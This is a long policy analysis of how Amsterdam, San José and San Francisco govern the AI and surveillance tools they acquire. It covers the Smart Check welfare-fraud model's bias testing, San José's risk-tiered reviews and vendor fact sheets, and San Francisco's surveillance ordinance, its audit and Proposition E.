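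No audit, breach or default under the clauses appears to have become public, so it is unclear whether cities enforce them. Vendors may be complying, or cities may be settling problems quietly, but it is at least as likely that few cities have ever carried out an audit.

The clauses also spread to the rest of Europe. *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI* (Naves, 2023) describes how the first European draft combined the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act with articles from Amsterdam's terms. Naves dates those terms to 2018, but NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* dates the start of the work to late 2019. A network of public buyers published the European clauses in September 2023 and updated them in March 2025, with one version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. Using them is voluntary, and the Commission's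 *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is not the Commission's official position.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, thinks the European clauses are weaker than they appear. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, he objects that they never define trustworthiness and leave most requirements to future technical standards or to the parties. A buyer who knows little about AI may then accept whatever the vendor proposes. He called the 2025 update "really minor" and found its commentary little help in applying the clauses.

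Neither set of clauses covers software that a city builds for itself. Van de Fliert, who worked on Amsterdam's terms, advised cities in *Political Framework of Digital Rights for the public buyer* (2021) to set the same transparency requirements for those systems, which Amsterdam largely did with Smart Check.

### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass the file to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city set out in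 2019 to replace the caseworker's initial check with a model. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

The Dutch had good reason to worry about such a plan. A national system that used an algorithm had helped wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

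Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. Its 15 variables included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the investigators.

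The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on a sample with such a high share of these cases will tend to flag too many people unless someone raises the threshold for flagging. The labels were also partly subjective, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices along with their expertise.

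### The welfare clients' council

In autumn 2021, city staff took the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, advocates and others that advises the city on welfare. In response to the council's criticism, the city reduced the number of variables and removed age, but the council was still unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate.

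The arithmetic supports the council's concern. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications in the later trial would have been fraudulent. If a model caught all of them but wrongly flagged a tenth of the other applicants, the city would investigate about 155 honest people. The city could reply that it was also looking for innocent mistakes that would leave people in debt, which are more common than fraud.

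Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

### Testing for bias

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff investigated the flagged ones again without consequences for the applicants. The city could then count false positives, or people the model flagged even though their applications did not warrant investigation.

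Several measures of fairness can be calculated from that count, and they can conflict. These figures for the original model come from Lighthouse Reports.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
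| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. By that measure, applicants without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

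Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers. They had the opposite tendency, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had warranted investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This made errors less common among non-Western applicants in the weighted data than in the original records. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

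This improvement made other disparities worse. Suppose the team had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged from 17.7% to 13.7% without losing any correct flags. Of the non-Dutch applicants the model flagged, only 28% would then have been flagged wrongly, against 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged, so the gap on that measure would have doubled. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew substantially in practice. The reweighted model also treated full-time parents worse relative to other applicants than before, which the city had not checked for.

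Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed for groups that differ in how often their applications warrant investigation. A model that flagged 34.6% of both groups, and wrongly flagged 13.7% of each, would be equal on the first three measures in the table. The fourth would still differ, at 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for the others, and the model would catch a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications that did warrant investigation. No model can equalise both the second and fourth measures for groups like these unless it makes no false accusations.

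Hans de Zwart, a former head of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, objected instead that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He argued that the city would struggle to notice.

### The live trial

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and investigators acted on its flags. Accounts differ on the trial's dates and on whether caseworkers also screened the applications. The joint investigation gives March as the planned start and describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model. The register entry gives April to July. Lighthouse Reports' technical account gives June to August and describes the model as replacing the caseworkers' screening entirely, in which case the city could compare the model's results only with the caseworkers'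 earlier ones.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones, and chance may also have played a part. If the trial had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in six. If the rates had been 20% and 24.4%, the probability would be about one in thirty. The trial would have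 included far too few migrant women from any one neighbourhood to show anything about them, which supports de Zwart's point.

The journalists' figures have limits too. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran their tests itself and sent them the totals. It could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the overall pattern.

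De Koning and others wanted about one more year to refine the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that the trial was over. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

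### Did the safeguards work?

Rotterdam shows what can happen without such safeguards. Its model ranked people already on welfare, using information that included their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists found it biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Outsiders could examine the model thoroughly only because the city shared the code and, by accident, the training data, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Rotterdam used the model on real people before dropping it.

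Amsterdam tested first, published its intentions, gave journalists its code and stopped when the results were bad. That is a success, and the city's approach did less harm than a scandal would have. But the model had already passed most of the safeguards. The official reviewers approved it, its bias test results looked good after reweighting, and the city reported the favorable findings in its register. Only the live trial revealed the problem, and it harmed the people who were wrongly flagged. Even then, the project ended because an official was willing to end it, while the team preferred to keep adjusting the model and test it again.

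Two months before the city ran its first bias test, the Participation Council had called for the project to stop, so its objection did not depend on the result. Critics can sometimes find evidence for such objections without a trial. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have identified its model's biases beforehand by examining the categories it used and their history in Dutch welfare policy. But whether a city should score every applicant to catch a small number of frauds is a political question, and a trial can only show the people deciding it how many honest applicants the model will wrongly flag. Amsterdam's elected council was a natural place to decide, but its members did not learn of Smart Check until March 2023, years into the work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing them rather than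 asking them to vote.

Rejecting the model leaves the caseworkers in charge, which is a problem for the objectors too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, accepts this and says the council always considered the existing system discriminatory. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, regards returning to that system as a decision with its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

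## San José: risk reviews and shared terms for buying AI

San José, California, reviews AI systems when its departments ask to buy them, and examines the riskier ones more closely. Its yearly checks of police technology are unusually informative. The city also started a coalition of governments that share questions and contract terms for AI vendors, much as Dutch municipalities share Amsterdam's clauses. But the purchase reviews and the shared terms mostly depend on a formal purchase, and employees of seven US cities have told researchers that their cities get much of their AI in other ways.

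### The review

San José's council approved a privacy policy in December 2020, and the city opened a Digital Privacy Office the following October to carry it out. The office started with privacy reviews and later added AI. Under the City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), a full AI review has seven steps:

1. A department proposes a purchase, or a vendor updates a product the city already uses.
2. The digital privacy officer estimates the risk.
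3. The department completes an impact form, and the vendor completes a fact sheet about the system.
4. The office consults the public if the risk is high or the system is of particular public interest.
5. The privacy and cybersecurity offices approve the proposal, reject it or ask for changes.
6. The city publishes the paperwork, adds the system to a public list and trains the staff who will use it.
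7. The department reports each year on how it used the system and how well it worked.

Purchasing staff first have to work out whether a product uses AI. They follow a checklist to see whether it uses data to make predictions or decisions, whether it augments or replaces human judgement, and whether the company's marketing uses words like "personalized" or "adaptive". A yes on any of these is enough to treat the product as AI. The marketing question is crude, but anyone can answer it without technical knowledge.

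The office estimates the privacy risk by asking what data the system collects, how it is meant to affect people, and whether they know about it and consent. The tiers below come from the city's *San José Digital Privacy Manual* (2023).

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Anonymous, or not about people | Names, addresses, photographs | Health, financial, criminal or immigration records |
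| Impact | Better services for everyone | A service for particular people who want it | Punishment or serious harm |
| Notice and consent | Clear explanation and recorded consent | Clear notice, perhaps without active consent | Little or no notice |
| What the tier triggers | Quick approval | Short privacy review, and perhaps public comment | Full privacy assessment, public comment, sometimes meetings in person, and referral to the city manager's office |

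Medium- and high-risk systems may also need a use policy, which San José calls a "data usage protocol". This policy includes what the department must report each year.

For AI, the office also considers whether people can opt out and how much harm the system could do. The harm depends on the kind of output, the amount of human oversight, the area of life affected, how long the effects last, and whether they can be reversed. If the risk tier is unclear, the office should normally choose the higher one. A low-risk system is also supposed to have known accuracy figures, so quick approval is less likely if the vendor withholds them.

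The tiers still leave a lot to judgement. One of the handbook's low-risk examples is software that builds a "comprehensive profile of a client" from data that staff enter. If those data included health or immigration records, the answers to the privacy questions would point to high risk. The handbook also treats software that evaluates loan applications as medium risk if a loan officer makes the final decision. As with New York's hiring law, the classification then depends on a human step that may involve little thought.

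The privacy office rarely rejects a project, and it expects to negotiate changes to most high-risk ones. A low rejection rate could mean that the office fixes bad proposals or that it lets them through. The evidence is mixed. According to the City of San José's *Privacy in Practice*, a page about past decisions, the city has rejected some technologies outright because they conflicted with its privacy policy. But the office approved round-the-clock video for a traffic camera pilot and only afterwards questioned whether investigators needed it. In the City of San José's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2021), updated after civil rights groups raised concerns, the office recommended removing the video if it was not essential and left the matter to "future discussions".

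San José's elected officials may also have less control over high-risk uses than a San Francisco audit suggests. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), in which the San Francisco Controller's Office recommends a similar approach for its own city, describes San José as requiring council approval for those uses. San José's own manuals are less definite. The privacy manual sends a new high-risk protocol to the city manager's office and then to a council committee, while the AI handbook lets the chief information officer decide whether a review goes to a committee.

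A project that fits an existing protocol can also skip drafting and public comment. San José had 149 licence plate cameras at the end of 2023 and planned to have more than 400 the next year, without changing the protocol. The mayor installed the 235th in April 2024, according to Dodge (2026) in *Why San José Leaders Embrace Flock*. A use policy written for a small network can therefore cover a much larger one, although the larger network reveals far more about where people drive.

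The San Francisco auditors also found that San José had four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team, while San Francisco had assigned one full-time employee to administer a law that puts most surveillance tools through the same process whatever their risk. However, San José's job advertisement for an *AI and Privacy Analyst I/II* described the post as temporary, with funding expected until June 30, 2026 and a possible extension.

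### What the yearly checks found

San José's gunshot detectors are microphones mounted alongside licence plate cameras. When they pick up a sound like a gunshot, the system saves a clip of about three seconds and alerts the police. Police staff later listen to each clip and decide whether the sound was a gunshot. The figures here come from the City of San José's *Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024).

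| Period in 2023 | Alerts | Gunshot | Not a gunshot | Unclear | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 to July 7 | 129 | 67 | 42 | 20 | 52% |
| July 8 to December 31 | 141 | 115 | 9 | 17 | 82% |

The improvement followed a recalibration of the system in July. The San Francisco auditors pointed out that their city's police reported only the number of alerts, which would have hidden the early problem and the improvement.

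The privacy officer reviewed the access logs, accuracy figures and a summary of the programme, and found that the police had complied with the protocol. That finding looks generous, because the protocol (City of San José, *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*) requires the police to count the gunshots that people reported to 911 but the system missed, and the annual report lists this number as "N/A". The stated reason is that the detection range varies with time and place. According to a footnote, the system missed a gunshot directly beneath a detector.

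Without that number, it's hard to tell how useful the system is. The city emphasises that nobody else had alerted the police to 172 of the 182 gunshots the system detected, or over 94%. But that figure doesn't show how many gunshots the system missed. It would have caught 91% of them if the area had 200 gunshots that year, but only 9% if there were 2,000. The police had no plans to renew the lease when the report came out.

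The plate readers photographed licence plates about 264 million times in 2023 and produced 167,014 "hits", or matches with a list of vehicles in active investigations. That is about one hit for every 1,600 readings. For the City of San José's *Annual Usage Report for Automated License Plate Readers* (2024), the privacy office ran its own accuracy test instead of relying on the vendor. The cameras read 317 of 358 plates (89%) correctly.

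The city concluded that accuracy was at least 80% in any weather, but the test was too small to establish that. On cloudy or rainy nights, the cameras read 21 of 26 plates correctly, and with so few readings the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to just over 90%. The report doesn't give how many hits came from misread plates, which would be the most useful figure for a driver worried about a mistaken police stop. San José does require a person to verify the plate.

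The privacy officer paid particular attention to who had searched the data. According to the access logs, all active users belonged to California law enforcement agencies. Most searches included a case number, but some gave only a description, such as "Stolen Vehicle", which makes it hard to check whether the officer had a real case. The privacy officer recommended more training on this.

A city's own logs may not record every kind of access. San Diego's privacy board considered this problem with Flock Safety, whose plate reader system San José also uses. According to the board's memo (City of San Diego, 2025), the logs probably cover only the city's portion of Flock's cloud storage. The board found no practical way for the city to confirm independently that nobody else had obtained the data, and recommended that Flock attest to this at least once a year. An attestation is useful if Flock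 would face legal consequences for lying, but the city would still be relying on the company's word.

The latest annual reports that are easy to find cover 2023, so they are a poor guide to the larger camera network San José has built since then.

### The public list

San José has kept a public inventory of its AI systems since January 2023, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024). The city's policy is to also publish the department's impact form and the vendor's fact sheet, which gives readers much more information than New York's annual list does.

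One reviewed system translates San José 311, the website where residents report problems and request services. A resident can file a request in Spanish or Vietnamese, city staff receive it in English, and the system translates the staff's reply. In its review, the city says it trained Google's translation model further on its own service requests. It also says that the only consequence of poor translation is loss of services, and that staff can correct errors by updating the model.

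According to the department's impact form, the City of San José had removed an earlier translation tool because residents complained that some of its translations were offensive. Someone reading the excerpted risk description in the review would not have been alerted to this harm, which is different from losing a service.

Vendors' answers can be much less informative. When San José asked Wordly, which provides transcription and translation, how it manages bias, the company answered that customers can report bias by email or phone. A resident who reads this learns little about the software, but can see that Wordly did not tell the city much.

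### The GovAI Coalition

San José started the Government AI Coalition (GovAI Coalition) around the end of 2023 to help local governments deal with AI vendors. Two of its documents are central to this work.

The AI FactSheet is a set of questions for vendors. San José's version covers training and test data, inputs and outputs, performance, bias, and the conditions in which the system works well or badly. Cities can put the questions into a request for proposals, the document that invites vendors to compete for a contract. San José's handbook suggests scoring each group of answers from zero to five, so vendors lose points for evasive answers.

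*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes the Vendor Agreement as a "plug-and-play legal addendum" that a city can attach to a contract. It requires the vendor to prepare an "AI incident response plan", "remediate AI incidents" and give the city a way to "monitor and audit AI performance". The city can enforce these terms after it buys a system, whereas the fact sheet only provides information before the purchase.

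Nobody appears to have published a count of the cities that use these documents. The best evidence is from Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found the cities through professional contacts, and ten of the employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents, so the sample probably overrepresents places with more staff and expertise. Three cities had already changed how they bought AI. Many employees had borrowed language from the coalition, but most of the cities planned to use only the items they considered most important.

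The coalition was new at the time, so more cities may use its documents now. San Rafael, a Californian city much smaller than San José, also uses risk tiers. Its *AI Use Policy* (2025) sorts AI into low, medium and high risk, though the city may not have taken the idea from the coalition. The policy assigns reviews of riskier tools to officials who have other jobs, including the city clerk and the risk manager.

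Some vendors cooperated with the cities in the interview study. One explained where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its policy to avoid using them there. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more accounts of vendors refusing to cooperate. Vendors cited intellectual property when they declined to complete fact sheets, and some would not say whether they would train models on the city's data. Three employees had asked for accuracy figures by demographic group but had not received them.

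Employees also had trouble using the answers they did get. A privacy manager whose city asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy wondered how anyone there would know whether the reported value was good. The fact sheet has no pass mark because the coalition lets each city decide how much risk to accept. That is reasonable for cities with data scientists, but less helpful for a small city whose purchasing officer has never bought AI.

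A vendor's refusal to share information had consequences only if the reviewer could stop the purchase. In one city with mandatory AI reviews, a vendor called basic performance information "proprietary", and the official in charge decided not to buy. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

### How AI arrives without a review

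Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process in which vendors compete for a contract. They did not count purchases, so "most" is an impression from the interviews, but the employees described several specific routes:

- **Small purchases.** Staff can buy cheap software with a government purchasing card. In one city, the technology department had little chance of noticing purchases below a threshold in the tens of thousands of dollars.
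- **Free services and trials.** An employee can start using a free chatbot or transcription tool without paying anything, and the city ends up with whatever terms the vendor offers.
- **Donations.** Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift.
- **Cooperative contracts.** A city can join a contract that another government has already signed, often without negotiating new terms.
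- **New features.** A vendor adds AI to software the city already owns.

Cities set spending thresholds because they have limited time and assume that expensive purchases are riskier. That works tolerably well for office furniture. But if 200 employees each buy a chatbot subscription for $20 a month, the city spends $48,000 a year without any employee spending more than $240. One employee may use the chatbot to polish emails while another, with the same $20 subscription, pastes in a family's case file.

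Cities can close some of these gaps. One city in the study sends even donations through its central purchasing office. San José reviews all new technology, whatever it costs, and several cities have separated their AI reviews from formal purchasing to cover free tools. These rules still depend on employees asking before they sign up for a tool.

New features are harder to catch because vendors can add them without the city doing anything. Suppose a city buys a video meeting service, and its privacy office approves it for calls between staff. Two years later the vendor adds an AI notetaker that records, transcribes and summarizes meetings. The contract and the price stay the same, so no purchase request reaches the privacy office.

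A social worker then uses the service to discuss a child's medical history with a colleague, and the notetaker joins automatically. Under San José's review questions, the city is now collecting a family's health information without notifying them or getting their consent, which moves the service into the high-risk tier. If the vendor keeps the transcripts to improve its models, the city may not be able to get them back. The recording could also be a legal problem, because San José's privacy manual advises staff to assume they need express consent to record anyone's voice.

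San José's handbook allows a vendor's update to trigger a new review, but someone has to notice the update and tell the privacy office. A contract could make this easier by requiring the vendor to give 30 days' notice of new AI features and keep them turned off until the city approves them. Regular checks of existing software would also help. The Paragon Fellowship's proposed risk framework for San José and other coalition members covers yearly software audits as well as purchases.

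One city in the interview study stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the company's AI notetaker. Dropping a product is harder when the whole city depends on it. Six of the 19 employees described trouble disabling AI features in such software.

### Does acting together give cities leverage?

In principle, cities acting together can get terms that one city cannot. Suppose a vendor earns $50,000 a year from each of 40 cities, and allowing audits would cost it $300,000 a year. If only one city insists on audits, the vendor would rather lose that customer. If all 40 insist, it stands to lose $2 million a year and should agree.

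The coalition's documents don't create this kind of leverage by themselves. They are shared templates, and each city still signs its own contract, so a vendor that refuses one city's terms risks losing only that city's business. Cities weaken their leverage further when they pick and choose clauses, because 40 cities may then make 40 different requests. Shared questions do help modestly, because a vendor can prepare one set of answers for many customers and so has one less reasonable excuse for not answering.

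Cooperative contracts come closer to real joint purchasing. Every city that joins later could get strong AI terms without hiring its own lawyers, but only if the government that negotiates the original contract includes them rather than accepting the vendor's standard terms. The coalition's members would therefore probably gain more from getting the Vendor Agreement into a few widely used contracts than from persuading hundreds of small cities to negotiate it separately.

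The usual objection is that large vendors refuse to change their terms for anyone. Johnson and colleagues don't break down refusals by company size, so their study can't show whether this is true, but the trouble with AI features in essential office software suggests the objection is often right. Such a vendor has many other customers who might demand the same concessions, and it knows a city can't easily move thousands of employees to another product. Even 40 cities acting together have little leverage if none of them can leave. Until they can, each city has to rely on the settings the vendor provides and keep its most sensitive files out of the software.

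## San Francisco: approval by elected officials before surveillance tools are used

In San Francisco, the elected Board of Supervisors must approve a new surveillance tool before most city departments can use it, whereas San José leaves most such decisions to its privacy staff. American Community Media's *Sanctuary or Surveillance?* reports that Aaron Peskin, the former supervisor who wrote the 2019 law, said in February 2026 that the Board had approved over 100 tools and rejected none. Like San José's low rejection rate, that record doesn't by itself show whether the reviews are lax. A more basic problem, according to the city's own records, is that the Board has never voted on most of the police department's tools.

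### The community control model

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) first proposed its Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) model bill in 2016. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* says the bill was a response to police spending hundreds of millions of dollars in federal anti-terrorism grants on surveillance equipment, usually without public debate. A council can question a purchase when it votes on the budget, but it may not hear about equipment bought with a grant.

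The current version, the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), requires a department to get approval before it applies for a grant. Donated and borrowed tools need approval too, so a gift like Palantir's to New Orleans would go to a vote. The department must publish an impact report and a use policy at least 21 days before the hearing. The council reconsiders each tool every year and must stop or restrict any that no longer meets its standard. Anyone can sue over a violation, and prosecutors can't use illegally collected data as evidence. Knowingly breaking the law is a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $2,500 per violation.

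Few places have adopted all of this. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) counted 15 local and regional bodies with general rules on surveillance technology by December 2020. All except New York required a council or similar body to approve new tools, and ten of the 15 let residents sue. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, found only three places that let courts exclude evidence obtained in violation of the rules. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, later counted 21 jurisdictions with CCOPS (Community Control Over Police Surveillance) laws, with more than 17 million residents in total.

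### From inventory to lawsuit

San Francisco's Board passed the amended ordinance by ten votes to one in June 2019, and it took effect the next month without the mayor's signature. The ordinance also banned city departments from using face recognition.

Departments first had to send the city's Committee on Information Technology an inventory of the surveillance tools they already had. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) defines these tools as devices and software that collect, keep, process or share information that can be associated with "any individual or group". The definition includes licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that forecasts crime, but excludes listed items such as office computers and medical equipment.

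To get a new surveillance tool, a department must write an impact report on how the tool works, where it may operate, what it costs and how it could affect civil liberties. The report must also summarise other governments' experience with the tool, including failures and abuses, a requirement found in few other city AI rules.

The use policy comes next and specifies which uses are permitted and forbidden, who may see the data, how long the department keeps it, and which other agencies may receive it. The committee originally drafted these policies from the impact reports, but departments have written their own since a December 2024 amendment. The committee considers each policy at a public hearing and makes a recommendation. The committee's advisory board consists of city employees, while the ACLU's model calls for a committee of residents.

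The department must post both documents online at least 30 days before the Board considers them. The Board then votes on the policy as an ordinance, so an approved policy becomes law. Under the Board's stated standard, a tool's benefits must outweigh its costs and its use must not have a disparate impact on any community. Read literally, the disparate-impact condition would rule out most police cameras, because police put more of them in some neighbourhoods than in others. In practice, supervisors can decide as they like under this standard.

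After approval, the department must report periodically on how it used the tool and whether the tool worked. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, the department may use an unapproved tool for up to seven days, but it must report the use to the Board within 60 days.

As a last step, someone who believes a department has broken the law can sue, but they must first give the city written notice and 30 days to fix the problem. They can then ask a court to order compliance, and the city pays their legal costs if they win. The 2019 text allowed "any person" to sue, but the current San Francisco Administrative Code limits this to people affected by the violation. That could be hard to show for people who don't know whether a tool recorded them. The Board deleted a criminal penalty from the draft before passing it.

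### What happens when nobody votes

The Board made another change to the draft that mattered more. For tools that departments already used, the original wording followed the ACLU's model. A department would have had to stop using a tool if the Board had not approved a policy for it within 180 days of receiving the policy. Under the final version, the department "may continue" using the tool until the Board acts.

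A department cannot use a new tool until the supervisors vote, so it has a good reason to finish the paperwork. But it can keep using a tool already in use until they vote, and the vote can only bring new restrictions, so it has a good reason to delay.

| Tool | Can a department use it before a vote? | What happens if the Board never votes |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, most departments | No | It stays unused |
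| Tool in use before the 2019 law | Yes | It stays in use |
| New tool used in an emergency | Yes, for up to seven days | The department must stop |
| New police tool, since April 2024 | Yes, but police must submit a policy within a year | It stays in use |

The Board had a practical reason to be lenient. Departments were supposed to submit policies for their old tools by the end of 2019, a deadline the committee later called unachievable, and the Board did not approve the first policies until July 2021. Under the original cut-off, even departments that met the deadline would have had to switch off their tools, including security cameras in libraries and homeless shelters, in mid-2020, more than a year before the first approvals. A cut-off for only the most intrusive tools would have kept some pressure on the police without this risk.

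### What the auditors found

The San Francisco Controller's Office published its audit of the law in October 2025. The auditors checked the approval process for one tool from each of 11 departments, half of the 22 that had approved policies. They checked the 2022 and 2023 annual reports for one tool from each of 12 departments. These were convenience samples, not chosen at random, so they can't give a citywide compliance rate. All 12 departments submitted their reports on time, for example, but even if the sample had been random, one in six reports citywide could still have been late.

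The auditors took the size of the backlog from the city's inventories, not from their samples. Departments had 53 approved use policies by August 2024. But 31 tools that were already in use in 2019 still had no approved policy, and 22 of those belonged to the police. They included GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots.

The committee blamed limited staff, uneven capacity across departments and the pandemic. It had received no extra money and had only one full-time employee to carry out the law. San Francisco had no risk tiers like San José's, so a device that anonymously counts people entering a park went through the same process as a drone capable of face recognition.

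The reports' lack of detail was a bigger problem than their lateness. In its report on drones, the Fire Department wrote only that "the technology has been used according to policy". The homelessness department wrote that its security cameras had been effective in keeping shelter clients safe, but gave no data. Neither report gave the supervisors enough information to judge whether to keep the tool.

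The police had posted six reports on emergency uses, two of which were 8 and 45 days late. Nobody was responsible for noticing such problems. The auditors could check only reports that departments had posted, so they too would have missed an emergency use that nobody reported.

The District Attorney and the Sheriff are largely outside the process. San Francisco is both a city and a county, and California law bars local rules that would obstruct investigations or prosecutions by a county's District Attorney and Sheriff. Either can exempt a tool by writing to the Controller to explain how the city's rules would obstruct this work, or to declare that even an explanation would obstruct it. The District Attorney has exempted 26 tools and the Sheriff 22. GPS tracking is therefore exempt when the Sheriff does it but not when the city's probation departments do. The auditors suggested that the city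 could still require policies and reports while keeping sensitive details confidential, which seems much better than requiring nothing.

They also recommended that the Board amend the law so that the city could match scrutiny to risk. The Board refused, giving two reasons that are hard to reconcile. It said that the committee had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice, and that the city treats all surveillance technology as risky for the sake of equity and consistency.

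### The police backlog

More recent figures suggest that risk tiers would help with only part of the problem. The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2026) lists 58 approved policies covering 93 tools as of March 2026. Thirty-six of the tools monitor social media, and the departments using them include the Arts Commission and the Ethics Commission. Only three of the 93 are police tools: gunshot detectors, licence plate readers and access to privately owned cameras.

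The same report lists 37 old tools still in use without an approved policy or a reviewed draft, and the police have 26 of them. These include hidden cameras and several programs for extracting data from phones and computers. It's unclear whether the backlog has grown since the audit, because the report and the audit sort tools differently. But approvals had nearly stopped, since the total rose by one from the 57 policies that the committee's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2025) had counted a year earlier.

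A tiered system would have saved the committee's employee some time on museums and libraries, but less than the number of tools suggests, because many departments share a single social media policy. It would not have given the police a reason to submit their own policies. Other departments got 90 tools approved despite the same pandemic and the same overstretched committee.

In June 2023 the advocacy organisation Secure Justice wrote to the police, alleging that they had broken the law by not submitting policies on time, and in July 2024 it began legal action against the city. Five months later the Board deleted the deadline. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), an amendment that passed by ten votes to none, lets departments use their old tools indefinitely but requires the committee to publish the size of the backlog every six months.

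The amendment also replaced annual reports on each tool with one combined report per department every two years. Departments no longer have to report whom they shared a tool's data with or its annual cost, which supervisors are supposed to weigh against its benefits. They do have to describe each policy violation, with its date and place, which is an improvement on the general summary they gave before. But most of the changes reduce the detail in reports that the auditors had already found too thin.

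### Proposition E

In March 2024 San Francisco's voters loosened the rules for the police. They passed Proposition E by 54% to 46%, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E, Limit Police Department Administrative Task Time*. It made three main changes to the surveillance rules:

- The police can acquire and use a new tool if they submit a policy within a year. They can go on using it after that unless the Board passes an ordinance rejecting the policy.
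- The police chief can approve public cameras after a community meeting, without a vote by the Board. San Francisco Police Department's *Chapter 19*, the text of the camera rules, still requires an annual report on them.
- Police drones that meet the measure's conditions no longer need a policy from the Board.

KQED's *Proposition E* reports that supporters argued oversight was delaying useful technology. Their complaint about delay had some basis. A draft policy for the police department's data extraction tool cleared the advisory board in June 2023, and one for its location trackers in July 2024, but both were still waiting for the Board in March 2026. The police already had the trackers and could keep using them in the meantime, so that wait did little harm. A similar wait for a new tool would have been a real obstacle, which the Board could have addressed by setting itself a deadline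 to vote.

A majority voted for the measure, so it is also hard to call it undemocratic. But voters approved a procedure for tools that nobody had named yet, whereas when the Board votes, it considers a particular tool with a published policy.

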